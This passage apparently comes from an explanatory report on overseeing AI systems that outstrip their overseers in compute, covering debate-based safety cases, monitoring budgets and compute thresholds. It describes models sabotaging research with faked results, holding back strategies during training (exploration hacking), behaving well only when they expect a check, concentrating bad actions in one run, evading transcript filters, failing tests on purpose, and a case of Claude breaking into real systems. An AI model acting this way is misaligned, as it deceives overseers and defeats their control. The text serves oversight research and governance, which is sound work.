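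In one example, one copy of the model answers staff questions but can't run code, and a second copy works in a data centre with no outside connection. Staff send the second copy a question. It works for perhaps 12 hours on something that would take a person one or two weeks, then sends back a research paper. Staff then reset the data centre. The main danger in this setup is sabotage, such as a paper with faked results.

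The safety case depends on four claims:

1. Training has taught the model to play the debate game about as well as it can.
2. A model that plays this well gives wrong answers in no more than a small fraction of cases.
3. That fraction stays small once the model is in use.
4. The model can't cause an unacceptable outcome with so few errors.

The first claim requires an equilibrium, in which neither debater could gain much by changing its strategy, and debaters that can reach it with realistic amounts of compute. Buhl and colleagues planned to use prover-estimator debate, and they allow the estimator a polynomial factor more compute than the prover. The argument therefore doesn't cover an honest estimator with a hundredth of the prover's compute. The sketch avoids this problem by training one model to play both roles.

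The model might also hold back during training by not trying some strategies, which is called *exploration hacking*. If it never tries an effective counterargument, training can't reinforce that argument, and people may not learn that it exists. Buhl and colleagues want an *exploration guarantee*, meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up much reward by leaving strategies untried, but they don't yet know how to get one.

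One of their ideas is to take many samples from a trusted model and see how much reward the best one gets. A model with more training should do at least that well, and if it doesn't, it may be holding back. A large compute gap weakens this test, because a strong model can easily match the best sample from a much weaker trusted model while still hiding its best strategies. Another idea is to keep training Bob while Alice stays fixed. If Alice's reward hardly falls, that suggests she wasn't holding back. But a weak Bob may also fail to lower her reward because he can't find her mistakes.

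For the second claim, Buhl and colleagues compare the debate with an imaginary process that follows every line of argument to the end and has a simulated human judge decide each one. The debate has to give almost the same answers as this process, and the process has to be right almost all the time. Obfuscated arguments threaten the first condition. The second fails if people share a bias or the simulated judge doesn't match real people. A compute gap makes both problems worse, because a stronger debater can search longer for a flaw that its opponent will miss or a question that the judge gets wrong. In prover-estimator debate, Alice may also be able to change a term's meaning from one sub-claim to the next, and a judge who sees only one sub-claim won't notice.

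The third claim relies on *online training*, which means continuing to train the model while it is in use. The company runs a debate about every answer and action and regularly updates the model on the results. If a debate uses twice as much compute as the action it checks, checking everything takes two thirds of the company's compute. At that ratio, a company that sets aside only 20% can check one action in eight, and the model may learn to behave well only when it predicts a check.

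The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions it takes to do serious harm. Suppose sabotage takes 20 bad actions, the model takes 10,000 actions in each 12-hour run, and bad actions occur independently. If the error rate is 0.1%, the model takes ten bad actions per run on average, and the chance of 20 or more is about 0.3%. If the error rate is 0.2%, the chance is about 53%, so the result is very sensitive to the bound from the second and third claims.

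Assuming that errors are independent is also generous. An average error rate of 0.1% over 100 runs allows 1,000 bad actions, and a deceptive model could save many of them for one run. More compute might also help it find a form of sabotage that takes five bad actions instead of 20. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that growing capability could reduce the number needed, and they limit their argument to systems that aren't extremely superhuman. Resetting the data centre is meant to stop the model from spreading a plan over several runs, but such separation can fail. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated. Several guarantees for debate also assume that copies can't communicate.

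As an extra check on the finished paper, the company trains another version of the model to find faults in papers, holds several debates about the paper, and uses it only if it passes every one. If a faulty paper has a 50% chance of passing each debate, it has a 0.1% chance of passing ten. A sound paper with a 95% chance of passing each debate has only a 60% chance of passing all ten. These figures again assume that errors are independent. If the paper contains a flaw that neither the checker nor the judge can detect, it may pass ten debates as easily as one.

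Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument this way. The argument also covers only low-stakes uses, where no small number of decisions can do much damage before the next update. In high-stakes uses, a single error may do that much damage, so the third and fourth claims fail even if the debaters are equals. One suggestion is to debate possible actions before the model takes any of them, but that would use still more of the oversight budget.

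### Google DeepMind's position

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's general position in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They see no fundamental barrier that would keep AI at human level, and they expect supervision to become harder as the capability gap grows, especially when systems work at great speed and scale. They therefore use AI to help people oversee sufficiently powerful systems.

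They also assume that general capabilities won't jump suddenly if inputs such as compute and research effort increase gradually. If so, developers can test their methods on each generation and don't need to plan for arbitrarily strong systems. A trusted older model is also more likely to be only slightly weaker than the one it checks. But capabilities could still improve quickly in calendar time, because the inputs themselves could grow quickly. If AI speeds up research, developers might have only weeks between generations.

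Performance on a particular task can still jump. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at AISI's hardest simulated network, while GPT-6 Astra broke into it in every run it completed. Gradual progress could produce such a jump. If an attack has 50 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the whole attack in about 0.5% of attempts. At 99% per step the figure is 61%, and at 99.9% it is 95%. The same effect could work against overseers if a small rise in the adversary's skill lets it complete a long deception that used to fail at some step.

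Shah and colleagues plan two lines of defence. The first is to train the model well, using AI-assisted oversight to supply accurate feedback. The second is to limit the damage if training fails. Developers treat the model like an employee who may be working for someone else, restricting what it can access and monitoring what it does. Access limits are useful against an adversary with more compute because overseers can deny the model the permissions a plan requires without understanding the plan. The limits still have to hold against an adversary that may be better than the overseers at finding security holes.

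The two plans differ in how they use what overseers find. Shah and colleagues warn that developers may not want to train a model on its monitor's reports, because it could learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it. Buhl and colleagues train on every debate, so their plan depends much more on a judge that the model can't learn to fool. That is the hardest thing to guarantee when the compute gap is large.

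### Reserving compute for oversight

One possible rule would require developers to spend a minimum share of their compute on oversight. If the share is *s*, and the system under oversight uses all the rest, the gap between total budgets is

(1 − *s*)/*s*.

A share of one third allows a gap of 2 to 1, 20% allows 4 to 1, and 1% allows 99 to 1. The rule would therefore limit one of the three gaps, and it would stop a company from cutting oversight whenever chips ran short.

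In the best-known pledge of this kind, OpenAI promised in July 2023 to give 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a team researching how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI broke up the team in May 2024. *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to the promised amount. Jan Leike, who had led it with Ilya Sutskever, said on leaving that it had sometimes struggled to get compute. The pledge also covered only computing power secured by July 2023, so its share of OpenAI's total would shrink if the company acquired more. If a company's computing power grows tenfold, 20% of the old amount is 2% of the new.

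In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Their proposal covers research funding in general, and no developer is known to have adopted a fixed minimum share of compute for checking models in use.

Anthropic's search for security incidents shows that overseers with limited compute can miss serious cases. The company first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests, and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. That search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude read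 the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, or about 2%. It found no further cases as serious as the first four. Filtering transcripts before reading them carefully lets overseers cover many more with limited compute, but the reader sees only what the filter flags. An adversary that knows how the filter works could try to avoid being flagged.

The main objection to reserving a fixed share of compute for oversight is that the right amount depends on the method. If a weak judge checks randomly chosen sub-claims, it may need little compute even against a dishonest system with unlimited compute. In prover-estimator debate, the known strategy for the estimator needs a large multiple of the prover's compute, so even half the total wouldn't be enough. A company could also meet the target by running poor checks many times, or by counting ordinary product testing as oversight.

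A developer can also drop a voluntary rule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports Nathan Calvin's criticism that the third version of Anthropic's scaling policy abandoned the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is useful while nobody knows how much compute oversight needs, but it also lets a developer reduce that compute under competitive pressure.

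### Limiting the ratio of system to overseer

A stricter rule would allow a developer to deploy a system only if its trusted overseer had, say, at least a tenth of its compute. In Engels and colleagues' estimates, oversight generally succeeded less often as the capability gap grew, which is a reason for such a limit. If progress is gradual, as DeepMind assumes, a developer might comply by making each generation only slightly larger than the last and using the older one as the overseer. No developer or regulator has adopted such a limit.

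The ratio would have to include the compute a model uses while it works. A ratio based only on model size would stay the same when a customer raised the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million, although the model could then complete much longer tasks. Developers control this budget, so they could limit tokens per task and raise the limit only when the overseer's budget also rose. This would be easier to enforce than a limit on capability.

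A single compute ratio would still be wrong for many tasks. A weak overseer can check a computer-verified proof however much compute it took to find, but even an overseer with as much compute as the system may fail to find the flaw in an obfuscated argument. The number of claims also matters, because an overseer with enough compute to check any one claim may run out when it has to check many, as honest parties can in blockchain dispute systems.

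A rule that requires large overseers may also force developers to use newer models that they have less reason to trust. A developer can know exactly how much compute an overseer has without knowing whether it is honest, so a small, familiar model that the rule excludes might be the better overseer.

### Allowing only tasks with checkable steps

Developers could instead let a strong model act without close supervision only when it can show its work in steps that people or trusted programs can check. This rule follows from the conditions of doubly-efficient debate, although Brown-Cohen and colleagues didn't present their theorem as a rule for deployment. The rule's advantage is that its guarantee doesn't depend on how much compute the adversary has. No major developer has adopted it as a general restriction.

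For the rewritten program, the engineer could accept changes that come with a checkable proof or a complete record of a calculation, but would not let the model decide alone whether a new design will be easy to maintain. Buhl and colleagues use a milder restriction, limiting their model to questions about AI research that don't involve value judgements, because they expect people to have fewer consistent biases on those questions. They still worry that good research judgement may be hard to defend step by step.

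Limiting the AI to tasks that people can check would rule out many of the most valuable ones, because checking the steps would take too long or nobody would know how to do it. Companies that followed this rule would lose business to others that didn't. People would also have to decide which tasks count as checkable, and passed tests could mislead them, because a program can pass every test the engineer thought of and still contain a backdoor that responds to one secret input.

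The rule works better as a guide to how much freedom to give a model than as a ban. The engineer might let the model make proved changes by itself, have a person approve changes that rest on judgement, and keep it away from systems where one bad decision would be hard to reverse. This also keeps the stakes low, as the debate safety case requires.

### Legal thresholds

Governments have put only one of these rules into law, the compute threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that the model doesn't belong in this category, and the Commission can add models that fall below the threshold. California's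 SB 53, a transparency law for advanced AI, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A 2023 US executive order used the same threshold for reporting requirements until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

These thresholds determine which developers have extra duties. They don't limit the compute gap between a model and its overseers or require any particular amount of compute for checking. A developer could train a model with 10²⁶ operations, oversee it with one that took 10²², and be in the same legal category as a developer whose overseer was as large as the model it oversaw.

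Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data and training methods let developers get more from the same number of operations. A threshold that counts only training compute also misses what a model gains from compute used after training. AISI found that the same trained model can complete hacking tasks several times as long when it gets 20 times as many tokens. A fixed threshold may therefore miss dangerous small models and include large ones that aren't dangerous.

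The usual reply is that regulators should use compute only as a first filter, to select models for closer examination. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends this use and advises against using compute alone to decide what precautions a developer must take. Compute is easy to measure, and a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test.

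Compute is also a useful measure when a model may be deceptive, because the model can hide a capability by failing a test on purpose but can't change how many operations its training took. Developers can also measure the compute it uses when it runs on their own machines. These measurements don't show how dangerous the model is, but they give overseers a reason to distrust a surprisingly low score if smaller models trained in the same way have already scored higher.
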